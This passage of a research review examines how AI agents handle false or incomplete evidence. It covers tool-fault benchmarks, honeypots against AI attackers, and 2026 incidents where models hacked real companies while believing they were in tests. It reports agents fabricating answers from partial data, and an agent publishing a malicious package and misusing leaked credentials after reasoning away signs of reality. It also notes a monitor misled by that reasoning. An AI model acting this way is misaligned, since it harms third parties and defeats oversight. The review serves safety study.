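Increasing model size alone may not solve the problem. Among the six open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on undisturbed tasks but only 5 in recovery. This is a loose estimate because the models came from several companies and differed in more than size.

Incomplete results cause agents particular trouble. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected faults into 2,100 runs with real files and databases. When a tool returned only part of the data, the four agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. When the system refused access to a file, they did so in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%, usually by reporting that they could not get the data. In one run, an agent received half the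 rows and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true total was 48,750. The researchers call such answers fabrications, though this agent had added up the rows it received and assumed that none were missing, rather than inventing a figure.

In 91% of runs where the data was incomplete or garbled, agents requested it again at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion". They also varied the reply while keeping the fault at the same point in the task. Agents finished with the correct answer in 42.0% of runs when they received misleading partial data and in 55.6% when they received nothing. A deceiver who can't forge a result could therefore still cause wrong answers by shortening a genuine one.

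### Finding the cause

An agent that knows what has gone wrong can often fix it. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested this with ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks that have faulty tools but can always still be solved. The best of 12 models solved 51%. After the first failed call, the models most often retried the same tool (44 to 76% of the time), but those that retried most did not do consistently better or worse than the others.

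Tian and colleagues then let five models retry the tasks they had failed in a sample of 200. Giving the models a brief description of the fault raised the share solved by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while ten more rounds of work without the description raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. The researchers conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck. But the models learned from the description that something was wrong, what it was and where it came from, so the experiment doesn't show which of these they had been unable to work out on their own.

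The description may also have suggested the remedy. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a program outside the agent that checks tool results against fixed rules, warns the agent when a result breaks one, and lists other tools it could use. On ToolMaze tasks, the improvement came from the list of tools, and a more detailed explanation of the fault added nothing. Kraishan's results are consistent with this. Agents that noticed a fault recovered somewhat more often than those that missed the same kind, but part of this gap came from differences between the models that noticed more faults and those that noticed fewer.

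ToolBench-X is less informative about false evidence than its size suggests. The models did best on "output drift" tasks, solving 58% on average, but in these tasks the value is correct and only its format has changed. The closest match to deception is cross-source conflict, where an answer depends on several tools whose results may be incomplete or inconsistent. The models solved about 32% of these tasks.

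The right response also depends on whether the cause was an accident. If a test result is wrong because a server returned an old copy of the seller's page, the agent should request the page again and can keep trusting the site. If the seller invented the result, the agent should doubt everything else on the site and on any other site the seller may run. ToolMaze and ToolBench-X score agents on finishing the task, and neither requires them to distinguish accidental faults from deliberate deception. Zhu and colleagues leave malicious interference to later work.

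### Whether reasoning helps

Kraishan compared three models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Both kinds recovered about equally often. These results may not hold for reasoning models in general, because there were only three pairs and just one showed a clear difference in noticing.

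Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a possible reason in *AgentNoiseBench*. They disturbed users' requests and tools' replies for 24 models, which lowered success rates by an average of 20.8% relative to undisturbed runs. When they read what the reasoning models wrote, they found that the models often mistook a disturbance for a meaningful clue and built an elaborate argument to explain it. They suggest, but did not test, that these models never learned to suspect a result because they were trained on carefully cleaned data.

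They also report that reasoning models were generally less robust, but their figures only partly support that. Eight models ran both with and without extended reasoning on τ²-bench, which tests agents that use tools during conversations. When the tools were unreliable, six of the eight lost a smaller share of their score with reasoning on. Kaynar and colleagues likewise found that agents' rate of false answers was 8.3 percentage points higher when they could not write out their reasoning first. Agents can use reasoning to check a result or to justify it, and these studies do not show what determines which they do.

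### How this compares with people

Agents show tendencies similar to several that Heuer and the military historians described in people, but researchers have tested some of the agents' tendencies much better than others.

| Tendency in people | Nearest finding in agents | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting new facts to an existing belief | Agents keep a false belief after seeing that it is false | Tested in a simulated home |
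| Clinging to first impressions | One false first result does some lasting harm, but disturbances midway do more than early ones | Tested, with mixed results |
| Overlooking missing evidence | Agents treat half the data as all of it | Tested directly |
| Giving a report too much or too little weight | A model's changes of belief had little to do with the strength of the evidence | Tested on one model playing poker |
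| Believing evidence after someone discredits it | Models keep information that the scenario has withdrawn | Tested on artificial scenarios |
| Explaining anomalies away | Reasoning models build arguments around a disturbance | Observed, but not reliably measured |
| Dismissing contrary evidence one piece at a time | None in these studies | Analogy |
| Getting used to an anomaly or a false alarm | None in these studies | Analogy |

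There is evidence of the first tendency in agents' beliefs as well as in what they say and do. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. They collected 100 cases in which an agent ignored what it had just observed, for example by looking for a knife after seeing one on the table. At each stage they asked the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a key was in a box, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. The agents had no firm belief before they acted. They formed a strong false one after acting but before seeing the result, and still held it, though less strongly, after seeing the result.

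When the researchers added a true description of the situation to the agents' context, the agents formed correct beliefs and completed more tasks. This suggests that the false belief was causing the failures, though the agents might also have used the description in other ways. The researchers had chosen cases in which agents ignored an observation, so the experiment shows how the failure happens but not how common it is. As a remedy, the researchers had agents write down what they expected an action to do and compare that with what happened. This helped small trained models a good deal, but added only about one to three percentage points for the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 when it was already reasoning before each action.

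Explaining away is the most important tendency for a plausible anomaly, and the hardest to measure. Kraishan tried to distinguish agents that acknowledged a problem from agents that noticed it and explained it away, but dropped the distinction because a human and the judging model disagreed too often about which was which. The difficulty is partly conceptual, because the innocent explanation is sometimes true. To count explaining away as a mistake, an experimenter would need matching cases in which the innocent explanation is correct.

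Agents accept wrong output from their tools when nothing about its presentation suggests an error. The best-supported parallel is research Kraishan cites on pilots and other operators of automated systems, who do the same, although the cause may be different. An agent used to check a tool's results may therefore miss the same errors as the person using it.

### False items left in the record

Silent recovery can cause harm when someone uses more of the agent's work than its final answer, as often happens. The shopping agent might buy a safer heater but leave the forged test result in its notes, where a later agent would read it without the genuine pages that helped the first agent choose well. Similarly, a written report might make the right recommendation but include the forged result in its comparison table.

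Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured how much it helps to record a mistake openly. An agent entered a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. A different model then took over with the first agent's history. In one version, the researchers added a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value. In another, they rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong one in the grid.

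The successor got 66% of the next entries right with the truthful note, compared with 51% with an equally long note that contained no information. It got 44% right with the rewritten history, compared with 50% with the original. Both edits contained the correct value, so seeing that value was not enough to help the successor. The edits also differed in other ways, including who appeared to be speaking, and the original mistake was the agent's own rather than one planted by an adversary. Still, the result is a reason to keep a false item in the record and mark it as false.

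Checking only whether an agent finished its task can miss this kind of damage. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* describes simulated airline tasks in which a lookup failed, and the agent changed records without evidence to justify the change and still completed the task.

### When the later results are false too

Most of these experiments let the agent recover from a misleading result. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* alters one tool result and leaves all later ones intact. ToolBench-X always leaves a path to the correct answer, and *AgentNoiseBench* keeps its tasks solvable. A deceiver has no reason to allow recovery and would try to make the next result support the misleading one.

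Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the false results continue. They kept the agent and its instructions the same and changed only what its search tool returned. These are the HotpotQA scores of the small model Qwen2.5-7B:

| What the search tool returned | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Honest results | 44.8 |
| A wrong page first, then honest results | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Wrong pages on related subjects every time | 9.5 |
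| Mismatched passages every time | 4.7 |

One wrong page lowered the model's score by about 6 points. When it repeatedly received wrong pages, it scored less than half of what it had with no evidence. GPT-4o did much better with a single false result, but when it received mismatched passages every time, its score fell to 2.8, from 52.7 with no evidence.

GPT-4o used 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps on average, so in many runs it probably kept searching until it ran out of steps. That is closer to confusion than to false certainty, and the score does not distinguish the two, so the result does not mean that GPT-4o believed the passages. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, used more cautious wording in the runs that failed but still followed the misleading evidence.

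Zhang and colleagues also tested a filter that accepted a result only if repeated searches agreed. When most results were false, the filter rejected nearly all the false ones for Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's answers improved only a little because it had to guess without the evidence. The filter made Llama-3.1-8B's answers worse. A deceiver could also defeat the filter by repeating the lie.

Even these persistent errors were milder than a planned deception, because the wrong pages were ordinary Wikipedia text on other subjects and weren't written to support a single false answer. An agent that found no tip-over switch in the heater's manual would probably search for an explanation, and the seller could have prepared a page saying that the manual describes last year's model.

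## Decoy computer systems as a test of attacking agents

Planned deception of this kind is routine in computer security, where the defender is the deceiver and the intruder is the target. Defenders use decoys, which are fake computers, files or passwords placed so that an intruder wastes effort on them or reveals itself. A honeypot is a decoy computer or service with no legitimate use, so anyone who connects to it is suspect. A planted password or key works in the same way, because nobody honest should ever use it. By September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had published guidance on decoys, according to Tracebit's *CISA's new decoy guidance*. (Tracebit is a company that sells them.)

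Tests with decoys are closer to a field trial than most of the experiments described so far. The intruder has its own goal, chooses its own actions over many steps, and fails if it relies on something false. ARTEX, one of the attacking programs tested below, also took part in real break-ins during 2026. But the tests ran on systems built for testing, where getting caught had no lasting consequences for the attacker.

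### Decoys against human professionals

In the Tularosa study, 139 professional penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, each spent a day attacking a simulated company network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results of 123 of them. Every network had 50 real machines. About half of the testers also faced 50 decoys, which responded to scans much like real machines but could not be broken into. Separately, about half of the testers read in their instructions that there might be deception on the network. This made four groups, one of which was warned of possible deception but faced no decoys.

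These are averages per tester:

| | Neither | Warning only | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks the tester reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected attempts to use one well-known Windows flaw on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys combined with a warning hindered attackers most. Adding the warning to decoys hardly changed the number of successful attacks, but it greatly reduced attempts to use the Windows flaw. A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect. Thirteen testers without decoys stole valuable files, compared with six who faced decoys, though a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 18.

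The warning seems to have made people look for the deception. Warned testers touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, and unwarned testers after 21. Warned testers also aimed the most popular attack tool at twice as many decoys (3.4 versus 1.7). Unwarned testers kept repeating attacks that could not work, and their screens showed nearly three times as many failure messages for the Windows flaw as any other group's. In pilot studies, people in this position had blamed the failures on their tools or themselves.

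Some of the measures can be interpreted in more than one way. Eleven warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned ones. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues count the lower number as lost progress, but testers who had learned to avoid decoys would also not try to log in to them. They also compared the groups on many measures and left out the pairwise comparisons that were not significant, so a few of the significant ones may be due to chance.

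Only one tester identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys. Heuer predicted that general alertness would lead to such mistakes. In the group that received a warning but had no decoys, one tester reported that the network was "filled with deception" and that they had spent a day on false trails.

### Decoys that an attacker can ignore

Early results with AI attackers looked promising for defenders. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them, where it sent about 90% of its commands to the decoys. But there were only two thefts, and if decoys made no difference, both would still fall among the ten runs without decoys about 6% of the time.

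Other defences target weaknesses specific to language models. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky used the models' biases and limited memory to hide valuable systems, lure agents into revealing themselves, and trap them in loops. SecurityBrief UK reports a Tracebit test in which a short text hidden in a fake secret triggered the attacking model's safety refusals. The share of runs that gained administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. This defence is closer to prompt injection than to deception, because the agent can stop without believing anything false.

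Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, used only fake assets with no hidden instructions as decoys. The target was a database of invented records, with a debugging page that leaked the real key. In the first trial, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside this leak. A small model read the real key and copied the records in six requests without opening any decoys. Ghifiardi ran each version only once, so the trial shows that an agent can bypass decoys but does not measure how often this happens.

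The main study therefore put the decoy where the leak had been. A 4-billion-parameter model, which is very small by current standards, attacked the database 20 times in each of three conditions:

| What the debugging page returned | Runs in which the agent stole records | Runs in which the system cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Nothing (the leak repaired) | 0 of 20 | 0 |
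| A planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Repairing the leak was enough to prevent every theft, but without the middle condition, the planted key would appear to have done so. Because the repair left no thefts to prevent, the experiment could not have shown any further protection from the key, though the key did add detection. With 20 runs per condition, the true theft rate after the repair could still be as high as 16%.

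Using a planted key is weak evidence that an agent believes the key is real. The attacker had no other key, and trying a doubtful one took a single request. A later trial with several agents included one that was on the system legitimately and already had a valid key. It still opened the debugging page, used the planted key instead of its own, and lost its access. This happened in one run, but it is stronger evidence of belief because the agent had a better option. It also undermines the assumption behind decoys that only intruders touch them. Ghifiardi recommends that defenders treat the use of a decoy as a strong but inconclusive sign of an intruder, and respond in ways they can reverse.

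### Attacks that succeed on a copy

Decoys placed beside a real weakness leave that weakness open. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* that one such defence, AgentTrap, lowered attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. They built a defence that instead moves the attacker to an isolated copy of the web application. Before an attack, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents study the application's source code and plan fake pages, passwords and secrets. During the attack, ordinary code monitors each visitor and, once a visitor takes the bait or attacks a spot that the planners expected, sends all its later requests to the copy. The copy has the same flaws as the original, so an attack can succeed there.

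Roh and colleagues ran the same automatic check on both copies, so they could tell failed attacks from attacks that worked on the decoy. Their attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack program that they ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Attacker and tasks | Real system compromised, no defence | Real system compromised, with defence | Attack worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
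| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of the 40 defended ARTEX runs in the middle row were missing or invalid. Roh and colleagues also did not test simply blocking the visitors that the code identified as attackers, which might have protected the real system equally well.

An attacker on the copy mistakes it for the real system, but its actions don't reveal the mistake because it would do the same things on the real one. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that ARTEX touched a decoy in all 59 runs of another test. That makes decoys useful as alarms, but touching one is weak evidence of belief, because an intruder exploring a system may touch many things without believing they are real. Roh and colleagues therefore looked at what ARTEX told its operator.

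ARTEX was given 120 tasks with decoys, using two versions of the defence, and 110 of the runs were valid. In 55 of the valid runs, the secret extracted from ARTEX's output was a planted fake. ARTEX reported the fake as genuine in 30 of these, questioned it in seven, and never recorded it as a finding in 18. In 20 of the 30, no attack had worked on either copy, so the false finding came from the bait alone.

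In ten runs, ARTEX reported that some item was a decoy or trap, but in five of those it still reported a planted secret as genuine. In one case, it recognized that an administrator's password was a decoy but reported a secret key from the same file as real. Whoever faked the password could also have faked the key, so ARTEX should have trusted the whole file less. Roh and colleagues did not reconstruct the order in which ARTEX found the items, but it had found both by the time it wrote the report.

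Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs. This may be because it is a better model, but its setup also differed from ARTEX's. Opus wrote its answer to a file, whereas the researchers had to extract ARTEX's from its output. Both attackers had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but only Opus was also told to list any decoys it saw. The undefended runs included the same warning about shortcuts, so the experiment does not test whether the warning helps.

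### Recognising a trap and attacking it anyway

Agents doing ordinary tasks sometimes notice a problem but carry on as before, and attacking agents do the same when they notice traps. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security firm Horizon3.ai, summarises a study in which the firm's Prinos, Brush and Denton showed 174 fixed snapshots of computer systems, such as file lists and server logs, to 21 models. The models marked which lines they would attack and which looked like traps. Forty-seven people had done the same exercise in an earlier study.

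The models attacked 78.5% of the traps, while the people attacked 37%. The models were also better at finding real weaknesses (77.6% against 44%). When a model expressed suspicion of a trap in its written reasoning, it still attacked the trap 73.4% of the time and marked it as something to avoid only 20% of the time. Models that expressed suspicion more often were no better at avoiding traps. Claude Opus 4.8 expressed suspicion of 98% of traps and attacked 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick expressed suspicion of 10% and attacked 68%.

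The white paper's examples show that these figures cover several kinds of behaviour. In one, a model calls a file an obvious honeypot and marks it for attack. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 says that something may be a honeypot but is worth probing, which is a gamble but doesn't contradict its stated belief. In a third, Kimi K2.5 correctly identifies two decoys and then attacks a different one that it had not suspected. The model attacks something it has firmly identified as a trap only in the first example.

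Even that can be reasonable if traps are cheap to trigger. Suppose an attacker thinks an item has probability *q* of being a trap, gains *G* if it is genuine and loses *L* if it is not. Attacking pays on average when

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*

If *q* is 0.9, attacking pays whenever *L* is less than a ninth of *G*. A questionnaire has no alarm to set off, so *L* was close to zero unless the model imagined one. An attack therefore does not show that the model mistook the trap for a genuine target. The people had no alarm to set off either, but they attacked half as many traps. They may have carried over caution from their work, where getting caught ends the job.

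Prinos and colleagues also found that decoys reduced people's attacks on real weaknesses by 22% but had no significant effect on the models' attacks. They advise defenders to use decoys to detect AI attackers, not to distract them. But the blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model answered a single prompt, without tools or memory. Decoys can't waste the effort of a model that can mark every line at once, but they can waste the effort of agents that work through an attack step by step, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's wasted commands show.

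### Whether a warning works on AI agents

A vague warning seems to hinder AI attackers at least as much as it hindered people. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes RedHerring, a defence that plants fake flaws in a program's code to occupy agents searching for real ones. When told that the code might contain decoys, Qwen3.8-Flash still found 37.2% fewer real flaws in code with decoys than in code without them. The notice reduced the effort it spent on decoys, but they still took up about 30% of what it wrote. The notice also reduced the number of flaws it found when there were no decoys. In the Tularosa study, a warning without decoys had no significant effect on people, though it may still have had some effect.

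Tracebit repeated the Tularosa design with AI agents. According to hrbrmstr, telling the agents that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success, including that of Claude Opus 4.7. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, says the same about Tracebit's 951 attacks by ten models. hrbrmstr thinks this conflicts with the questionnaire, where models that were looking for traps attacked them anyway. Both results could be right, because a warned agent might keep attacking decoys and also abandon real targets it distrusts.

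A false warning about particular targets had a much larger effect. In *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026), Tracebit planted a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. The report reduced the number of runs in which four models (GPT-5.6 Cyber and three Chinese models) reached at least one of their objectives from 39 of 40 to two of 40. Some stopped early and left alone systems they could have broken into.

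This is stronger evidence of false belief than agents touching decoys, however many do. An attacker loses very little by trying a decoy, but an agent that gives up a real target loses what it came for, so it is acting as if the report were true. Tracebit has a commercial interest in the result. It also found that more capable models were harder to deceive. When it combined the report with eight other tricks, those four models reached no objective in 40 runs, while Claude Opus reached one in three of ten runs and OpenAI's Astra in eight of ten. But Astra took far longer, averaging 81 minutes per run instead of nine.

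Explaining in detail how to recognize decoys has the opposite effect from a vague warning. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compares two versions of an attacking agent that had the same tools and used the same three open-weight models. Only one version's prompt explained how to interpret signs of well-known honeypots. That version correctly identified 97% of the 1,008 honeypots it faced, while the other identified 19% of the same number. False alarms on the one kind of real service tested were also lower with the explanation, at one in 142 compared with seven in 142.

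The signs appeared in the tool outputs about equally often in both versions, so the uninformed agent usually had the evidence but did not recognize what it meant. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that framing, not evidence, limits detection. But the prompt both raised the subject of deception and told the models what a fake would look like, which gave them the specific prediction they needed to test for deception. A warning would presumably help an attacker less if nobody had described the decoy to it. The test also included fake industrial controllers but no real ones, so it cannot show how often the informed agent would have mistaken a real controller for a fake.

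The same study separated what the agents believed from what they would do. After scanning a network, the agents chose their next step twice, once normally and once after learning that honeypots were present. Of the targets they had first planned to attack, they switched to avoiding 23% in the normal case and 40% after learning about the honeypots. Some of the avoided targets were real, so part of this caution hurt the attacker.

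Uninformed agents still recommended attacking 27% of the targets they had already called honeypots, and informed agents 21%. Agents in this study could choose to sabotage a honeypot, and an agent that did so was acting on its belief that the target was a honeypot. The result may therefore differ from the gap that Prinos and colleagues found, although it looks similar.

### Whether decoys mislead or confuse

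A single decoy usually misleads the attacker. Ghifiardi's planted key was the only one available, and nothing about it suggested a second possibility. Roh and colleagues' copied application works the same way, because the attacker has no reason to think there are two systems. Tracebit's fake report also misleads the attacker, but by making real targets look fake.

A large number of decoys can confuse an attacker, though the Tularosa results show that this depends on what the attacker suspects. Where decoys were present, they made up half of the machines, and 52% of the commands that named a machine's address named a decoy. Random choice would give about the same figure, so the testers seem to have been unable to tell decoys from real machines. Testers who had not been warned about decoys had little doubt about which machines were real, because they wrongly assumed that all of them were, but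 they were confused about why their attacks kept failing. At the end of the day's testing, equal numbers of them described the network as secure and as insecure.

The warning replaced the testers' false certainty with doubt. The one tester who identified some decoys wrote that every machine "seemed like it could be a honeypot". In Daniel and Herbig's terms, the deception moved from misleading towards confusing, which they regard as a partial failure for a deceiver who wanted to mislead. Here it helped the defender, who only needed to keep the testers away from the real machines, whatever they believed about the fake ones. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that people who know about the deception give up sooner, which would make a warning more harmful to a defender who wants to watch an intruder at work.

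## When an agent takes the real world for a simulation

One tester in the Tularosa study was warned about deception and concluded that the network was full of it, although the tester faced no decoys. The tester mistook something real for a fake, which is the opposite of accepting a forgery. Several AI models made the same error in 2026, with more serious results, when they broke into real companies' systems during security tests and treated those systems as part of the exercise.

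Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four such cases involving its Claude models. All four occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, when in fact they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this error to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, which built the tests.

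Nobody engineered these contradictions, but they put the agent in the position a skilled deceiver tries to create, where a series of plausible anomalies conflicts with a statement from a trusted source.

### A malicious package on the real internet

The incident involving Claude Mythos 5 concerned Anthropic most. The model's task was to hack a fictional company. Its immediate surroundings were simulated, so part of what it had been told was true. But by its 30th action, it had found credentials that let it reach the real internet.

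The model then read a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a certain Python package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. If the model registered a package under that name, the company's systems would install it and run whatever code it contained. By action 69, the model had decided to do this.

At action 81, the agent encountered a bot check on PyPI's registration page and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people's systems and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated, partly because it did not recognise the issuers of the sites' security certificates, although the certificates were genuine. The computers' clocks also showed 2026, which it took as proof that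 the environment was staged. The date was correct, but a model's training data ends before the model is used, so the correct date can seem to be in the future.

The model spent most of the session trying to open an account. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. At action 396 it wondered whether the simulation's payment service had a button for pretending to pay. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked and published the package at around action 1,400.

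Fifteen outside computers installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages, but the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session ended while the model was preparing another package.

People who build these exercises do copy realistic details, so each explanation was easy to accept, and a single realistic detail deserved little weight. Many together deserved more, as they would have for a Soviet analyst in 1941, even if a thorough simulation could have produced several at once. But the model sometimes treated realism as a sign of a more elaborate simulation, and by that reasoning no amount of realism could have changed its conclusion.

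### Whether the model believed it

Anthropic showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model in the original run had clearly judged only 1% that way. The comparison shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but it somewhat overstates the bias, because the fresh copies had not read that they were in a simulation, and a careful reader who had would also discount these signs.

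The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. That share had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, although the evidence had grown stronger. It rose to about 40% after the software summarised the model's context for the second time, but it had fallen after the first summary, so summarising does not reliably raise it. The model's stated belief evidently depended on more than the evidence.

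Changing that stated belief did not necessarily change what the model did. The researchers reran it from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45%. Adding signs of a simulation instead made it less likely to mention that the target might be real, and made no clear difference to its actions either. Only a flat statement that the computer was live on the public internet always stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

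In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude believed the registry was part of the simulation. In September it withdrew such strong claims because they relied on the model's statements about itself. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Some weak evidence also comes from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated, the tool's output described them as real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. If the stated belief was partly an excuse, giving the model better evidence would not have been enough to prevent the behaviour.

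Anthropic could not trace the error to one cause. It suggests that training may contribute, because many training tasks take place in simulations, where "this is simulated" is usually the right guess.

### The other incidents

After its target machine shut down, an unreleased research model went looking for another and tested whether the internet was real. It found that a security certificate exactly matched the genuine one, a well-known public file store was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet, and broke into a stranger's system. Later it recognised a real company's name and stopped. Stopping was partly luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the company's name was replaced with a fictitious one, the model never stopped.

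Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and recognised that the company was real, but wrongly believed it had permission to enter the company's system. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission, so asking only the first question would have missed the false belief. In reruns, a record showing that the company had existed for years made no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%.

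Google confirmed a similar case in September. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, believing they were authorised targets, and stopped once it determined that they were real. Irregular had designed the tests around a fictional company whose name happened to match a real internet domain. Meta had confirmed in August that one of its models breached another company. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes Meta as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. Less is public about what Meta's model believed its target was.

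All of these cases involved Irregular's tests, so the cases are weak evidence of how often agents make this mistake elsewhere. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as its four. It treats a case reported by the UK's AI Security Institute separately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

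### Sadat's visit and the defector Nosenko

People reject genuine evidence too. In November 1977, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt announced he intended to visit Jerusalem. According to Heuer, Israeli military intelligence judged that this was most likely a ruse to hide attack preparations. The suspicion was understandable, because Egypt had launched a surprise attack on Israel only four years earlier. But Sadat was sincere, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979. Heuer points out that people remember deceptions more easily than occasions when nobody deceived them, so they tend to overestimate how common deception is.

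Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer, defected to the United States in 1964. CIA officers argued for years about whether he was a genuine defector, and the agency confined him for more than three years before accepting that he was. Heuer uses the case to illustrate how hard it is to disprove deception.

Heuer also thinks people are too ready to see a plan behind events and too slow to consider accidents and blunders. The Claude models reasoned in a similar way. Mythos 5 attributed one oddity after another to the designers of the exercise, when the real cause was a connection someone had left open. When asked what the real company's site was, Opus 4.7 gave an average probability of 47% that it belonged to a company taking part by arrangement with the organisers, and only 25% that it belonged to a company with no connection to the exercise.

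The comparison has limits, since the Israeli analysts and the CIA distrusted a possible enemy, while Mythos 5 doubted what it saw because it trusted what its developer had told it. Its error is more like that of someone who believes a cover story.

Heuer suspects that mistakes like Israel's are common, and that historians seldom study them because nothing dramatic follows. An exception is the case of leaked war plans whose recipients rejected four of the five that were genuine. Tests of AI agents also seldom measure how often an agent rejects true claims, since most count the falsehoods it accepts. One of the few results on this is POTEMKIN's finding that agents reject some true claims when the wording is hedged.

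### When an agent should stop even though it is probably right

Anthropic later created a branch of the Mythos 5 run, in which a researcher asked the model for the probability that the target was real. The model answered 5%. The researcher pointed out that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. The model replied that 5% had been a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% at most.

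Neither figure justified the upload. Suppose the upload would do 1,000 units of harm if the system is real and none if it is simulated, while stopping to ask would do 1 unit. At a 5% chance that the system is real, the expected harm of going ahead is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 units, so the agent should stop and ask even though it is 95% sure that the upload would do no harm. At 1%, the expected harm is 10 units, which is still more than the harm of asking.

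In general, if *p* is the probability that the system is real, *H* the harm if it is, and *c* the cost of stopping to ask, the agent should stop when

*pH* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*H*

Here *c*/*H* is 0.001, so the agent would have to be more than 99.9% sure it was in a simulation to continue. The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that asking would prevent the harm. If nobody is available to answer, stopping may mean abandoning the task, which would make *c* larger. But even if *c* were 20, the agent should stop if it sees a 5% chance that the situation is real.

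The same reasoning applied to Sadat's visit. Israel could decide what to do without first settling whether he was sincere. It could receive him and keep its army ready, because staying ready was a small burden compared with a surprise attack, while refusing him might have lost a chance of peace.

Mythos 5 also argued that registering a throwaway account was not itself the harmful act. This is a fair point about that one step, since a small *H* allows a larger *p*. But the model was less likely to reconsider once it was under way. The researchers' reminder about which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when it came just before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. An agent that puts off the question until the harmful step may by then judge it less well.

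The formula also fails if the agent can argue *p* down to zero. When Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming it was certain the situation was simulated in 56% of cases, and stopped or did less in only 7%. Its arguments could persuade other models too. An automated monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could read its reasoning, and about 50% when the monitor could not. It is therefore safer for *p* to be estimated by an evaluator that has not read the agent's case for continuing.

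### Whether such an agent would be useful

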